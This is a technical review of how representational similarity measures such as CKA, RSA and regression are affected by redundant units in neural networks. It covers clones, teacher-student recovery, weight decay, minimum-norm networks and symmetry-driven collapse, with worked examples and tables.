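When CKA is close to 1, a rotation and a single rescaling nearly align the two layers. Linear regression can use that same map, so high CKA guarantees good linear prediction. Prediction can be either good or poor when CKA is low.

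The measures agree only partly. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2024 comparison by Soni and colleagues in which scores across many models correlated at 0.73 between ridge and RSA, 0.67 between ridge and CKA, and 0.64 between RSA and CKA. They suggest that redundant features could explain the disagreements, but so could uneven sampling of the brain. Recording many neurons from one patch of cortex affects an RSM in the same way as duplicating their features. If a region has K patches with equally strong and unrelated similarity patterns, a recording from just one patch has an RSA score of 1/√K with the whole region, or 0.5 for four patches.

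### Choosing a measure for its invariances

One reply is that no measure is wrong, and that researchers should choose one that ignores the differences they don't care about. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) argue that similarity always depends on the kind of predictor one allows. Two layers that look different when only rotations can be used to align them may look identical when any linear map can. On this view, CCA and regression are suited to measuring what a linear readout could recover from a layer, because a readout can undo any invertible linear map. They list CCA with CKA and RSA as measures that typically ignore rotations and uniform scaling, but plain CCA ignores all other invertible linear maps too.

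Measures that ignore more differences also lose information. Wu and colleagues compared 35 vision models, all trained on the same ImageNet images, to test how well each measure separated families of models with different architectures or training methods. They scored separation as the gap between the average similarity within families and the average across families, relative to the spread of the similarities. RSA scored 3.95, CKA 3.91 and soft matching 3.59, while linear regression scored lower. The stricter measures were also better at distinguishing regions of the human visual cortex.

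This is good evidence that strict measures detect real differences between models. But a family is defined here by how its models were built and trained, and training could leave a characteristic pattern of scales and copies that has no effect on the function. A measure that registers redundancy might be better at recognising families because it detects this pattern. So we can't conclude from this result which measure best reflects what a network computes.

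Behaviour would be a more direct test, but the evidence from it is also disputed. A 2024 study by Bo and colleagues found that RSA and CKA tracked models' behaviour better than ridge regression did. Yamins and Nayebi object that the study mixed trained networks with randomised ones, which differ greatly in both geometry and behaviour. They predict that ridge would do better among networks that all perform a hard task well, but they haven't tested this.

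A researcher could also remove specific redundancies before comparing layers. Rescaling every feature to length 1 and deleting exact copies would make RSA ignore scaling and duplication without making it ignore arbitrary linear maps. But two units in a trained network may be almost identical, and a rule for exact copies would count both. The rule would also keep every added feature.

### Can any measure of activations ignore auxiliary features?

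No useful similarity measure computed from activations alone can ignore auxiliary features, which a network computes but does not use. Suppose a score S compares a layer with a fixed reference and ignores auxiliary features. Let F and G be any two sets of features that hidden units can compute. If a network uses F and carries G in idle units, S must give the combined layer the same score as F alone. Another network could use G and carry F in idle units. Its activations would be identical, so S must also give the combined layer the same score as G alone. F and G therefore have the same score, and since they could be any features, S gives every layer the same score.

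For example, a layer with the units ReLU(u), ReLU(u + √2), ReLU(v + √2) and ReLU(v) can compute either the original XOR function or the reference function, depending only on the readout weights and the output bias. The argument applies to every measure in this section, including CCA and regression, and more data or better statistics would not solve the problem.

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves a comparable limit on using activations to predict how training on one task will help with another. Two tasks can produce identical activations even though training on them would push the final layer's weights in perpendicular directions. In one test, the prompts to a language model stayed the same and only the required answer words changed. Using activations to choose the best training source was right 20% of the time, no better than chance, while a method that also used the model's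 errors was right 66.7% of the time. This result concerns learning rather than redundant features, but activations are insufficient for a similar reason.

A measure that ignores auxiliary features therefore needs information from outside the layer. Yamins and Nayebi propose reducing each network to a minimal one and then giving every remaining feature equal weight in the RSM. This removes idle units, surplus copies and differences in scale, but requires access to the network's weights. The minimal network may also not be unique, since the two tent networks are both minimal but have different features. Yamins and Nayebi prove uniqueness only for typical networks and under further assumptions.

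Armenta instead compares what he calls knowledge matrices. For a ReLU network, this matrix shows how much each input number contributes to each output near a given input, with one more column for the biases. At almost every input, it depends only on the function the network computes, so no parameter symmetry can change it. But it describes the whole network rather than a hidden layer. It also isn't always more useful than hidden activations, which worked better with five of six detectors when Armenta tried to detect images altered to fool a classifier.

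Model stitching compares a layer in network A with a layer in network B. It trains a map from A's activity to B's, passes the result through the rest of B, and measures how well B still performs its task. An idle unit in B makes no difference, because the rest of B doesn't use its output. Almudévar and Ortega stress that two layers are functionally similar only if stitching works in both directions. An idle unit in A can still raise the score, because the map may use information that the rest of A does not use.

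## Do trained networks contain redundant features?

How much auxiliary features distort comparisons in practice depends on how common they are in trained networks. Three claims need separate evidence: networks with redundant features exist, ordinary training produces them, and these features account for much of the variance in a layer's activations.

Redundant features certainly exist, because anyone can add an idle unit to a network, but that doesn't show whether training produces them. Theiss and colleagues added the idle unit to their XOR network by hand, and they describe their work as theoretical at present. Braun and colleagues deliberately steered their networks towards the elephant pictures. To learn what training does, we need networks that nobody designed to be redundant.

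### Units that wide networks can do without

Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, asked why image classifiers can become much wider without losing accuracy. They looked for two kinds of "frivolous" unit that a narrower network could do without. Removing a prunable unit barely changes the output. The activity of a redundant unit, in their narrower sense, is a weighted sum of the activities of other units in the same layer.

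To measure prunability, they switched off randomly chosen units and checked how many test images kept their predicted label. A network's score was the share of units they could switch off before 20% of the labels changed. To measure redundancy, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a layer's activity varies most. If 30 directions explained 95% of the variance in a layer of 100 units, they counted 70 units as redundant.

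They applied both tests to small networks trained on synthetic data and to standard image classifiers trained on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet datasets, at widths from a quarter to four times the usual size. In an untrained network with random weights, doubling the width should on average double the number of frivolous units. In the trained networks, the number more than doubled in every case except the redundant units of the Inception-v3 classifier and the prunable units of ResNet56 classifiers trained on random labels. The number of other units also grew, but more slowly, so the wider networks did use some of their extra width.

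Frivolous units multiplied even in networks that had memorised randomly labelled images, so they are not a sign that a network has found a simple rule. Their type also depended on the spread of the initial weights, which is unrelated to the task. Casper and colleagues trained AlexNet classifiers that differed only in width and in this spread. With one common initialisation, wider networks became more resistant to the removal of units. With another, they gained little resistance, but their units became much more correlated.

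### Exact and approximate redundancy

Prunable units resemble auxiliary features and redundant units resemble surplus copies, but the categories don't match exactly. Casper and colleagues show this with three ways of doubling a layer without changing the network's function. Copying every unit and giving the copies readout weights of zero makes the network both more prunable and more redundant. Adding idle units with unrelated features makes it more prunable but not more redundant. Copying every unit and giving the two copies large readout weights of opposite sign, such as 50.5 and −49.5 in place of 1, makes it more redundant but not more prunable, because deleting either copy changes the output drastically unless the other copy's readout weight also changes.

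The table applies the two definitions to these cases and a few others.

| Unit | Does deleting it alone change the output? | Is its activity a weighted sum of others? | Its role |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle unit with a feature of its own | no | no | auxiliary |
| copy of a used unit, with readout weight 0 | no | yes | surplus copy |
| one of two copies with readout weights 50.5 and −49.5 | yes | yes | surplus copy |
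| one of two copies with readout weights 5 and −5 | yes | yes | auxiliary |
| weakly active unit with a large readout weight | yes | no, but PCA may discard it | essential |

Idle units with their own features changed the XOR geometry most. PCA would not identify such a unit as redundant, because it adds a new direction to the activity. Random removal may also miss it. Suppose a layer has 100 units, of which 50 are idle and 50 are necessary. Switching off 20 units at random would remove about ten necessary ones, so the layer could get a low prunability score even though half its units are idle. Casper and colleagues chose random removal because finding the largest removable set is computationally intractable.

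The tests can also give false positives. A prunable unit may have a small effect on every output without changing which label gets the highest score. And a weighted sum of other units that matches a unit on one dataset may not match it on other inputs. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the unit ReLU(x + 2) equals 2 ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), so a network could drop it and adjust the readout weights of the other two. But at x = −1.5, ReLU(x + 2) is 0.5 and the replacement is 0. The three units bend at different points, and no parameter symmetry removes any of them.

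A feature that nearly copies another can still affect the network's output. For example, tanh(1.01x) and tanh(0.99x) are almost identical, so a correlation test would treat one of them as redundant. But with readout weights of 50 and −50, the pair contributes about x(1 − tanh²x), which is 0.42 at x = 1. If the incoming weights were exactly equal, the pair would contribute nothing. An exact copy is always redundant, but whether a near-copy is redundant depends on the readout weights.

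### Groups of units that carry the same information

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) studied the last hidden layer of wide image classifiers. They kept a random subset of its units, set the others' activities to zero, and measured accuracy without retraining. They drew 500 subsets of each size.

Above a critical size, a subset still classified almost all the training images correctly. It also performed about as well on test images as a complete network whose last layer had the same number of units. Doimo and colleagues call such a subset a clone.

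| Training data | Units in the last hidden layer | Smallest clone | Clones that fit in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, odd or even | 512 | about 50 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | about 100 | about 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | about 200 | about 5 |

They then used linear regression to reconstruct the whole layer's activity from one subset. For clones, R² was close to 1, and the remaining errors for different units were almost uncorrelated. With n units, the excess of test error over that of a large ensemble of networks shrank in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many units halved the excess. This is consistent with independent errors, because averaging independent measurements reduces their error at the same rate. They concluded that clones carry the same information and differ only by small, independent noise. This noise is a fixed difference between units and doesn't vary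 when the network receives the same image again.

Clones differ from duplicate groups in two ways. First, each clone is a set of 50 or more different units that carries the same information as the other clones, but its units need not have counterparts in them. Second, removing clones raises the test error because the network loses the benefit of averaging over noisy copies, whereas merging exact copies has no such effect. The surplus units in these classifiers are therefore useful, even though a tenth of the layer is enough to fit the training data in the MNIST network.

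A subset can also pass the subset test without preserving the network's function. If a layer consists of ten equal copies of each feature and only one copy of each is kept, all the class scores shrink to about a tenth of their size. Apart from the effect of output biases, the highest score stays the highest, so the network keeps its accuracy although every output has changed.

A wide classifier trained on CIFAR-10 developed clones with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but not without it. The network also had to classify its training images perfectly. In one run, the reconstruction errors became steadily less correlated until epoch 160, when the full network reached zero training error. Subsets of 128 and 256 units reached zero training error about 20 epochs later. On ImageNet, Doimo and colleagues widened the last layer of a ResNet50 classifier to 8,192 units, but it still misclassified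 about 8% of its training images. Even 4,096 of those units could not reconstruct all the relevant variation in the layer, and none of the signs of clones appeared.

Widening a layer was neither necessary nor sufficient to make it redundant. Widening only the earlier layers made the last layer redundant in one experiment, but widening only the last layer did not make it redundant in a network too narrow to fit its training data.

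These results seem to conflict with those of Casper and colleagues, who found frivolous units in ImageNet classifiers and saw only modest effects from weight decay. The results probably differ because the studies used different criteria for redundancy, though they also used different architectures. A network can keep 80% of its labels and 95% of its variance after losing many units, even if it needs all of them to fit its training images. Looser criteria classify more units as redundant, and neither study counted units that are redundant at every possible input.

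### Wide students of small teachers

On real tasks, nobody knows the smallest network that computes a trained network's function. Martinelli and colleagues avoided this problem by training student networks to reproduce the outputs of a smaller teacher network. They wanted to recover the teacher's weights from its inputs and outputs alone. Students as narrow as the teacher usually get stuck. For one teacher with four hidden units, none of 20 students of the same width reached zero loss. Wider students succeed much more often, but their extra units make the teacher's weights harder to identify.

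If a student matched its teacher perfectly, its units would fall into duplicate groups, zero groups and the other types described earlier. Larger students stop slightly short of zero loss, so their units fit these types only approximately. Martinelli and colleagues found near-copies of the teacher's units in such students, and other units that point in arbitrary directions. The near-copies recur across students because every student has to reproduce the same teacher, while the other units vary because the task doesn't determine their incoming weights.

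Their algorithm, Expand-and-Cluster, uses this difference to recover a hidden layer:

1. Widen the students until they can reach a loss close to zero.
2. Train several students of that width from different random starting weights.
3. Pool the hidden units of all the students and group those with similar incoming weights. For ReLU units, compare only the directions of the weights, since their lengths are arbitrary.
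4. Discard groups that are small relative to the number of students, and groups whose members point in different directions.
5. Replace each remaining group with one unit, taking its incoming weights from the student with the lowest loss and adding up that student's readout weights within the group.
6. Fine-tune the resulting network.

They tested it on 150 synthetic teachers with two to eight hidden units, whose functions resemble XOR or a checkerboard. With students four times as wide as the teacher, the algorithm recovered 118 of the teachers to within the computer's numerical precision. Of the recovered networks, 111 had the right number of units. The other seven had up to four extra units, which belonged to zero groups or had constant activity.

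For teachers trained on images, the recovery was close but not exact. Martinelli and colleagues reconstructed 15 teachers with one hidden layer of 64 to 256 units, trained on the MNIST digits, pictures of clothing or CIFAR-10, again from students four times as wide. Ten of the reconstructions had less than 10% more units than the teacher. The worst, of a ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10, had 92% more. Three quarters of each student's units were surplus, and in most cases the method removed nearly all of them and left units whose incoming weights pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the teacher's.

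Three existing pruning methods did worse on an MNIST teacher, and none both reached the teacher's size and reproduced its outputs closely. The surplus in a wide student seems to include more than units that can be deleted gradually. However, Martinelli and colleagues suspect that the methods fell short because shrinking a network step by step may trap it in a poor solution.

Sareen and colleagues describe individual student networks in enough detail to count each type of unit. They trained a student with three hidden units to match a teacher with two. One student unit copied the first teacher unit, and the other two both copied the second, splitting its readout weight of 10 into 6.62 and 3.38. This student therefore had one surplus copy and no auxiliary feature.

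A student network with ten hidden units, trained to match a teacher with two, had both extra copies and auxiliary units. Eight of its units formed two groups of duplicates, one for each teacher unit. Only one unit in each group was needed, so the other six were extra copies. The remaining two units were auxiliary, and their readout weights cancelled. This pair arose during training and was not built in by hand, so training can produce auxiliary features.

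This is direct evidence, but it comes from a very small network. Sareen and colleagues chose an activation function for which every perfect student must consist of zero groups and copies of the teacher's units, so the surplus units had to be one or the other. A single student also can't establish the usual proportions of the two. They trained convolutional networks and small Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, too, but there they measured the curvature of the loss and the speed of training rather than the types of unit.

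Teacher–student experiments also differ from ordinary training in ways that probably make redundancy easier to find. The target outputs contain no noise, a small network can reproduce them exactly, and training continues until almost no error is left. A classifier trained on real labels may use its extra units to fit exceptions in the data, in which case those units are not surplus.

### Copies that form early in training

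Copies of a feature can form long before a network reaches a low loss. In an early stage of training called condensation, the incoming weights of many hidden units turn towards a few shared directions. This typically happens when the initial weights are very small.

A network of tanh units without biases shows how this happens. While the weights are tiny, tanh(w · x) is almost equal to w · x, and the network's output is close to zero. With a squared-error loss, gradient descent then changes the incoming weights of unit j in proportion to

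aⱼ Σ y(x) x, summed over the training inputs,

where y(x) is the target output. The sum is the same for every unit, and the readout weight aⱼ affects only the speed and sign of the change. All the incoming weights therefore grow along one line. Once this growth exceeds the small random starting values, the units are nearly parallel.

The incoming weights of ReLU units can align along several directions, because each unit learns only from the inputs on which it is active. One can merge ReLU units whose incoming weights and biases are positive multiples of each other, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number. Parallel weights are not enough to merge tanh units, because tanh(x) and tanh(3x) are nearly proportional when x is small but have different shapes over a wider range. Units that condensed early may therefore separate later and compute different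 features.

Condensation tends to copy useful features rather than auxiliary ones, because the shared direction comes from the targets. Doimo and colleagues cite several theoretical analyses of fully trained, very wide networks with one hidden layer, in which the best solutions also duplicate the key features of synthetic data. But the clones in their own networks formed only late in training, so it isn't clear that early condensation explains them.

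### Vision networks with different geometries

A less direct approach is to look for networks that behave alike but whose activations have different geometries. *Representation can dissociate from function and behaviour in task-optimised vision networks* (Theiss, Fausten and Wichmann, 2026) reports such a dissociation in networks trained for vision tasks. Theiss and colleagues list it among several observed dissociations that their theory of parameter symmetries could explain.

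Redundant features could produce a dissociation like this, but so could other causes. Two image classifiers may agree on a test set but disagree on other images, as the six types of XOR solution do. They may also compute the same function with no redundant features and still differ in geometry, as the two tent networks do. To show that redundant features are the cause, a researcher would have to remove them from both networks, confirm that the functions stayed the same, and show that the geometries became more alike.

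There is also some evidence that vision networks can't change their geometry much during training without performing worse. In *The Performance Cost of Representational Misalignment*, researchers trained more than 60 large vision models while pushing their activations towards or away from a reference (a theoretical model, a pretrained network or a set of brain responses). The models that they pushed away performed worse on their tasks. A network with enough spare units could become less similar to a reference without performing worse, by developing strong idle features. The drop in performance therefore suggests that training changed features the models were using. They may have had too few spare units, or the optimiser may have failed to find a solution that preserved performance.

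### How much of the variance is redundant?

The results of Doimo and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much of a layer's variance comes from surplus copies, loosely defined as all units beyond the first clone. If one clone in the MNIST network contains a tenth of the units, chosen at random, it has about a tenth of the layer's total variance, and the surplus copies have the other 90%. In the two CIFAR networks, their share is about 80%.

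This kind of repetition may hardly affect the geometry. If a layer consists of ten similar clones, its RSM is about ten times that of one clone, so its correlation with any reference is about the same as a single clone's. Only uneven copying would change the balance between features, and the reconstruction test doesn't show whether the copying is uneven.

Auxiliary features are a bigger problem, and the same experiments provide little evidence about them. A high R² means that a subset of units contains nearly all the information in the layer, but not that the output uses this information. If every clone included its own version of an auxiliary feature, each clone would still reconstruct the others.

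The earlier XOR comparison gives an idea of how large the auxiliary share must be before it matters. The table shows results for different strengths of the idle ReLU(v + √2) unit.

| Share of the layer's variance from the idle unit | RSA correlation with the reference |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.03 |
| 10% | 0.12 |
| 25% | 0.39 |
| 42% (one unscaled idle unit) | 0.69 |
| 74% (the same unit scaled by 2) | 0.97 |

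An auxiliary share of a few per cent would hardly change this comparison, but a share of a quarter would make two almost unrelated geometries look moderately similar. The numbers would differ for other networks, but the effect depends on the size of the share, so it isn't enough to know that trained networks contain some auxiliary units.

None of the studies in this section measured that share in a trained network or looked for redundant features in a large language model. The widest layer they tested for redundancy was the 8,192-unit layer of the ImageNet classifier, where clones did not appear. The Transformers that Sareen and colleagues trained predicted single characters of *Alice in Wonderland* and were at most 128 units wide between layers.

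Extrapolating from the small networks to current models would be risky. The teacher–student networks had several times as many units as their task needed, and the classifiers developed clones only once they fitted their training data perfectly. Large language models don't predict their training text perfectly, and nobody knows how many units they need. They might have few redundant features because they need nearly all their width, or many in some layers and almost none in others.

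## What makes training remove or keep redundant features?

Among networks that compute the same function, training often favours those with small weights, most commonly because of weight decay, which adds a small multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. An active idle unit increases that sum without improving the output, so we would expect weight decay to remove it. We can check how far this is true by first finding the networks with the smallest weights, then asking whether gradient descent reaches them.

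### The cheapest way to compute a function

Minimum-norm selection means choosing, among networks that compute the same function, those with the smallest sum of squared weights. Take a single ReLU unit whose incoming weights and bias have length p and whose readout weight is a. Positive scaling can change p and a, but not the product p|a|, which sets the size of the unit's contribution to the output. The unit's squared weights add up to

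p² + a² = (p − |a|)² + 2p|a|

Only the first term can change, so the sum is smallest when p = |a|. For example, the XOR term 2 ReLU(u) has p = 1 and a = 2, so the sum is 5. Writing it as √2 ReLU(√2 u) gives p = a = √2 and reduces the sum to 4.

An idle unit has a = 0 and adds p² to the weight penalty. The penalty is smallest at p = 0, which makes the unit's activity zero at every input. Two copies with readout weights 5 and −5 disappear for the same reason, since their contributions cancel and removing both lowers the penalty without changing the output.

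A minimum-norm ReLU network can keep surplus copies of a useful unit, but they don't change the geometry of its activations. Replacing √2 ReLU(√2 u) with ReLU(u) + ReLU(u) gives two units with p = a = 1, and the total squared norm of the weights is still 4. The feature's weight in the representational similarity matrix (RSM) is also unchanged, since 1² + 1² = (√2)². Copies whose readout weights partly cancel, such as 7 and −5, have a larger squared norm, so minimising the norm rules them out.

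Theiss and colleagues prove the general version for networks with one hidden layer and positive scaling. The squared weights of every network in a symmetry orbit add up to at least

2(‖β₁‖ + ‖β₂‖ + …), with one term for each essential class,

where ‖β_q‖ is the size of the summed rescaled readout of class q. To reach this minimum, a network must set all the weights of units outside the essential classes to zero. Its other units must have p = ‖a‖, and units in the same class must not work against each other. The auxiliary part of the RSM is then zero, and the features of each essential class have a total weight of ‖β_q‖. The number that sets a class's contribution to the function also sets its weight in the geometry.

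The theorem requires that the essential units can also supply the function's linear part. They have some freedom to do this, because a class can divide its β_q between units that compute ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), and each division adds a different linear part. But f(x) = x has no essential classes, so its lower bound is zero. No network that computes x can reach that bound, so the auxiliary features stay.

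A class's contribution, in this sense, is the sharpness of its bend, which can differ greatly from its effect on the output. The pair 50 ReLU(x) − 50 ReLU(x − 0.01) rises from 0 to 0.5 between x = 0 and x = 0.01, then stays flat. Each of its two classes has a β of magnitude about 50, so each feature gets about 35 times the weight of ReLU(x + 1), whose β is √2. Yet ReLU(x + 1) adds more to the output than the pair at every x above −0.5.

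### The XOR network with minimum weights

The XOR network 2 ReLU(u) − ReLU(u + √2) + 1/√2 meets the feasibility condition. Its summed rescaled readouts are 2 and −√3, so the sum of its squared weights can fall to 2(2 + √3). This sum excludes the output bias, which doesn't affect the hidden layer.

| | Original network | Minimum-norm network |
|---|---|---|
| Squared weights of the ReLU(u) unit | 1 + 4 = 5 | 4 |
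| Squared weights of the ReLU(u + √2) unit | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2√3 ≈ 3.46 |
| Total | 9 | 4 + 2√3 ≈ 7.46 |
| RSM weight of ReLU(u) | 1 | 2 |
| RSM weight of ReLU(u + √2)/√3 | 3 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |

The correlation with the reference network from the other XOR family stays at −1/29, as it does under any rescaling of the two units. The selection rule does change the correlation when the network has an idle unit. The idle ReLU(v + √2) that raised the correlation to 0.695 also raises the sum of squared weights from 9 to 12, so minimum-norm selection removes it and the correlation returns to −1/29.

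### Limits of the selection rule

A function can have several minimum-norm networks with different geometries. For a ReLU network with one output, Theiss and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm geometry is unique if the condition above holds and the essential classes' vectors of incoming weights and bias are linearly independent. All six types of XOR solution meet both conditions, so each function has one minimum-norm geometry at every width of two or more.

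The tent function fails this test. The two narrowest tent networks, whose geometries are mirror images, can both reach the minimum of 4 + 4√2, or about 9.66. A network with six or more units can mix the two in any proportion and still reach this minimum. Extra width therefore adds new geometries, although none of them contains an auxiliary feature. Failing the test doesn't always mean that the geometry varies. For example, the function ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) also has three bends and fails the test, but its geometry is fixed because reversing any part of it would reduce the slope on the right, and the other units couldn't make up for it.

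The rule also works differently without positive scaling. In a tanh unit, a larger readout weight can't make up for smaller incoming weights, but the readout weight can be split among copies of the unit. For the term 6 tanh(2x), the sum of squared weights is 4 + 36 = 40 with one unit, 26 with two copies, 24 with three and 25 with four. The sum is smallest with three copies, which triples the feature's weight in the RSM. Penalising large weights can therefore create surplus copies in a tanh network and let them affect the geometry.

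Another version of the rule penalises squared activations on a chosen set of inputs, together with squared readout weights. It usually removes auxiliary features too, but it may have no solution. Theiss and colleagues give the example of ReLU(x − 2) on the inputs −1, 0 and 1, where the unit is never active. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its readout weight by 10 leaves the activations at zero and cuts the penalty by a factor of 100. Each repetition lowers the penalty further, but it never reaches zero because a readout weight of exactly zero would change the function. No network therefore has the smallest penalty.

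### Why small weights might be useful

Braun and colleagues prove that both versions of the rule give a unique RSM in linear networks with one hidden layer. The squared weights of the linear network that copies two numbers add up to 22 when its hidden units compute x₁ + 3x₂ and x₂, but only 4 when they compute x₁ and x₂ directly. The networks with the smallest sum differ only by rotations and reflections of the hidden layer, which do not change the RSM.

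In the earlier task of linking items such as a pea to their categories, the network with the smallest activations and readout weights had an RSM that reflected the hierarchy of categories. The RSM of the network with the smallest weights overall mixed this hierarchy with similarities between the input patterns. Braun and colleagues call these geometries task-specific because the training data determine them completely.

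They then asked what a network would gain from a task-specific geometry. It would not gain robustness to noisy inputs. In a linear network, input noise increases the expected error by an amount that depends only on the product of the two weight matrices, and therefore only on the function the network computes. Error on new data also depends only on that function. Both results extend to exact symmetries in nonlinear networks, since two networks that compute the same function produce the same output for a noisy or unfamiliar image.

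Noise in the weights favours a task-specific geometry. Perturbing a readout weight changes the output in proportion to the unit's activity, and perturbing an incoming weight changes it in proportion to the readout weight. For suitably scaled noise, the expected error of a linear network therefore grows with the sum of its squared activations and squared readout weights, and the networks that minimise this sum are the most robust to this noise.

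An idle unit is harmful under this kind of noise because any disturbance to its readout weight lets its activity affect the output. Copies are less harmful. If two copies split a readout weight equally, the variance from noise in the incoming weights halves, because independent disturbances partly average out, but the variance from noise in the readout weights doubles.

Braun and colleagues found this difference in ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units, trained on MNIST digits from eight random starts. They expanded or rescaled each network without changing its function, then added noise to its weights. Test error rose faster in the networks with idle, copied or rescaled units than in the originals, though copies did less harm than idle units. When they added noise to the images instead, none of these changes made a difference to test error. Image noise was more harmful only in networks whose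 weights they had altered along directions in which the training images never vary, which does change the function. These experiments show that lean networks tolerate weight noise better, but not that training favours such networks.

### Following the gradients

For a squared-error loss, let e(x) be the output minus the target at input x. Gradient descent changes a unit's weights in proportion to

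- readout weight: −Σ e(x) σ(w · x + b)
- incoming weights: −a Σ e(x) σ′(w · x + b) x

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function and the sums run over the training inputs. If a = 0, the incoming weights don't move. The readout weight does move if the unit's feature correlates with the remaining errors, so training tends to put idle units to use. Once the errors reach zero, both changes are zero. Without weight decay, a unit that is idle at that point keeps its feature however long training continues.

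While errors remain, two copies with readout weights 5 and −5 get equal and opposite gradients on their incoming weights, so they stop being identical and no longer cancel in the output. Copies with equal readout weights get the same gradient and stay identical. More generally, Sareen and colleagues show that a copy with a share α of the original readout weight gets α times the original gradient on its incoming weights, so copies with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 drift apart.

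Training with weight decay cannot settle at a point with an active zero group. Identical units have the same loss gradient on their readout weights, while weight decay pulls each readout weight towards zero in proportion to its size. The two can balance for every unit only if all the readout weights are equal. In a zero group the readout weights also sum to zero, so each must be zero. The loss gradient on the incoming weights is then zero, so weight decay leaves them at rest only if they are zero too.

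| Redundant units | Zero error, no weight decay | At rest with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Idle unit | keeps its feature | all weights zero |
| Copies with readout weights 5 and −5 | keep their features | all weights zero |
| Copies with equal readout weights | stay identical | can remain |
| Copies with unequal readout weights | stay identical | can't remain as they are |

This holds for any smooth activation function, as long as weight decay also applies to the biases. Without weight decay on the biases, an idle unit becomes a constant unit, which affects neither distances nor correlations between RSMs.

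This decay can be slow. If the penalty is λ times the sum of squared weights and the learning rate is η, each step multiplies an idle unit's incoming weights by 1 − 2ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the weights take about 6,900 steps to halve. Halving them cuts a ReLU unit's contribution to the RSM to a quarter. Lowering the learning rate during training, as is common, slows the decay further.

### The scale of the initial weights

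Even without weight decay, small initial weights limit how strong an idle ReLU unit can be. Multiplying each weight by its own rate of change shows that a² and p² change at the same rate, so a² − p² stays constant during training. (This is exact only for very small steps.) A unit whose readout weight ends at zero therefore has

p² = p₀² − a₀²

where p₀ and a₀ are its initial values. Its incoming weights can't end up longer than they started.

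For example, a unit that starts with p₀ = 1 and a₀ = 0.5 and ends up idle has p ≈ 0.87. If both initial values were 100 times smaller, p would be about 0.0087 and the unit would contribute 10,000 times less to the RSM. Useful units have to grow to the size the function requires, so they would dominate the geometry. This limit doesn't apply to cancelling pairs, because both units in a pair can have large incoming and readout weights.

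The argument fits the results of Flesch and colleagues, whose networks compressed irrelevant information only when they started from small weights, but it can't fully explain them. A network with large initial weights can often learn by slightly adjusting the readout weights of many random features. Those readout weights are rarely exactly zero, so most of the features count as essential, even though their form comes mainly from the random initialisation.

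### Symmetries that trap a network

Swapping two hidden units leaves the loss unchanged. Ziyin (2023), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, treats this swap as a reflection, which leaves the weights unchanged only when the two units are identical. Ziyin proves that gradient steps from such a point keep the units identical, and that strong enough weight decay makes them identical at every minimum.

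Replacing two units with two copies of their average lowers the sum of squared weights by half the squared distance between them. Moving the units apart can reduce the error, but when they are nearly identical, this reduction is also at most proportional to the squared distance, because swapping the units doesn't change the loss. A finite amount of weight decay can therefore outweigh the reduction in error and make the units exactly identical. In ordinary linear regression, by contrast, weight decay shrinks the coefficients but doesn't generally make any of them exactly zero.

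The same competition determines whether a small unit grows or dies out. Suppose a ReLU unit keeps a fixed direction, and let G be the size of the sum of e(x) times its feature, with the feature scaled to p = 1. The errors make p grow at rate Ga and a grow at rate Gp, while weight decay shrinks them at rates 2λp and 2λa. The unit grows if G is greater than 2λ and dies out if G is smaller. Weight decay therefore removes useless features, but also useful ones that would reduce the error too little.

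Ziyin also shows that noise from training on small random batches can push units together even without weight decay. Suppose half the batches multiply the distance between two units by 1.6 and the other half multiply it by 0.5. The average factor is 1.05, so training on all the data at once would separate the units. But one step of each kind multiplies the distance by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, so with random batches the distance almost always shrinks towards zero in the long run.

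These forces can leave a network with too few distinct features. In *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024) trained ReLU networks on MNIST, starting with some identical hidden units. Standard training couldn't separate the copies, and the final loss depended on how many there were. When they changed weight decay to pull each weight towards a small, fixed random value instead of zero, the number of initial copies no longer affected the final loss.

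In an image model trained without labels, 70% of the directions in the last layer had almost no variance, and a linear classifier using this layer got 22.2% of CIFAR-100 images right. With the remedy, no direction collapsed and accuracy rose to as much as 32.5%. Small random offsets made no significant difference to the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, so these traps seem to be a problem only in some settings.

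Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, conjecture that regularisation limits how many distinct units a layer can keep, however wide the layer is. Weight decay confines the units to a limited region of weight space and merges those that come too close together, so only a limited number fit. They prove a special case, and in their experiments the number of dimensions in a layer's activations levelled off as the layer got wider, if training included weight decay or batch noise. If the conjecture is right, width beyond the limit can add only copies and dead units. Ziyin and colleagues accept that symmetry may produce such effects only when combined with weight decay, noise or something similar.

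### Does ordinary training come close to minimum norm?

At a global minimum of the loss plus weight decay, a network has the smallest weights that can compute its function at that width. Otherwise, smaller weights could give the same loss with a lower weight decay penalty. But gradient descent may not reach a global minimum, and training usually ends before the weights stop changing.

Training doesn't always produce a minimum-norm network. Sareen and colleagues' ten-unit student kept a pair of auxiliary units that cancelled each other out. Deleting the pair would have reduced the sum of squared weights without changing the function.

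Training can even move away from small weights. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025), gradient descent and related methods often reached regions where the incoming weights of two units become equal while their readout weights grow towards plus and minus infinity. The loss keeps falling there, but so slowly that the network seems to have settled in an ordinary minimum. Together, the two units approximate the slope of the activation function with respect to the incoming weights, so the pair isn't redundant, just as the near-copies tanh(1.01x) and tanh(0.99x) aren't. Weight decay should stop the readout weights from growing without limit, because it penalises their squares.

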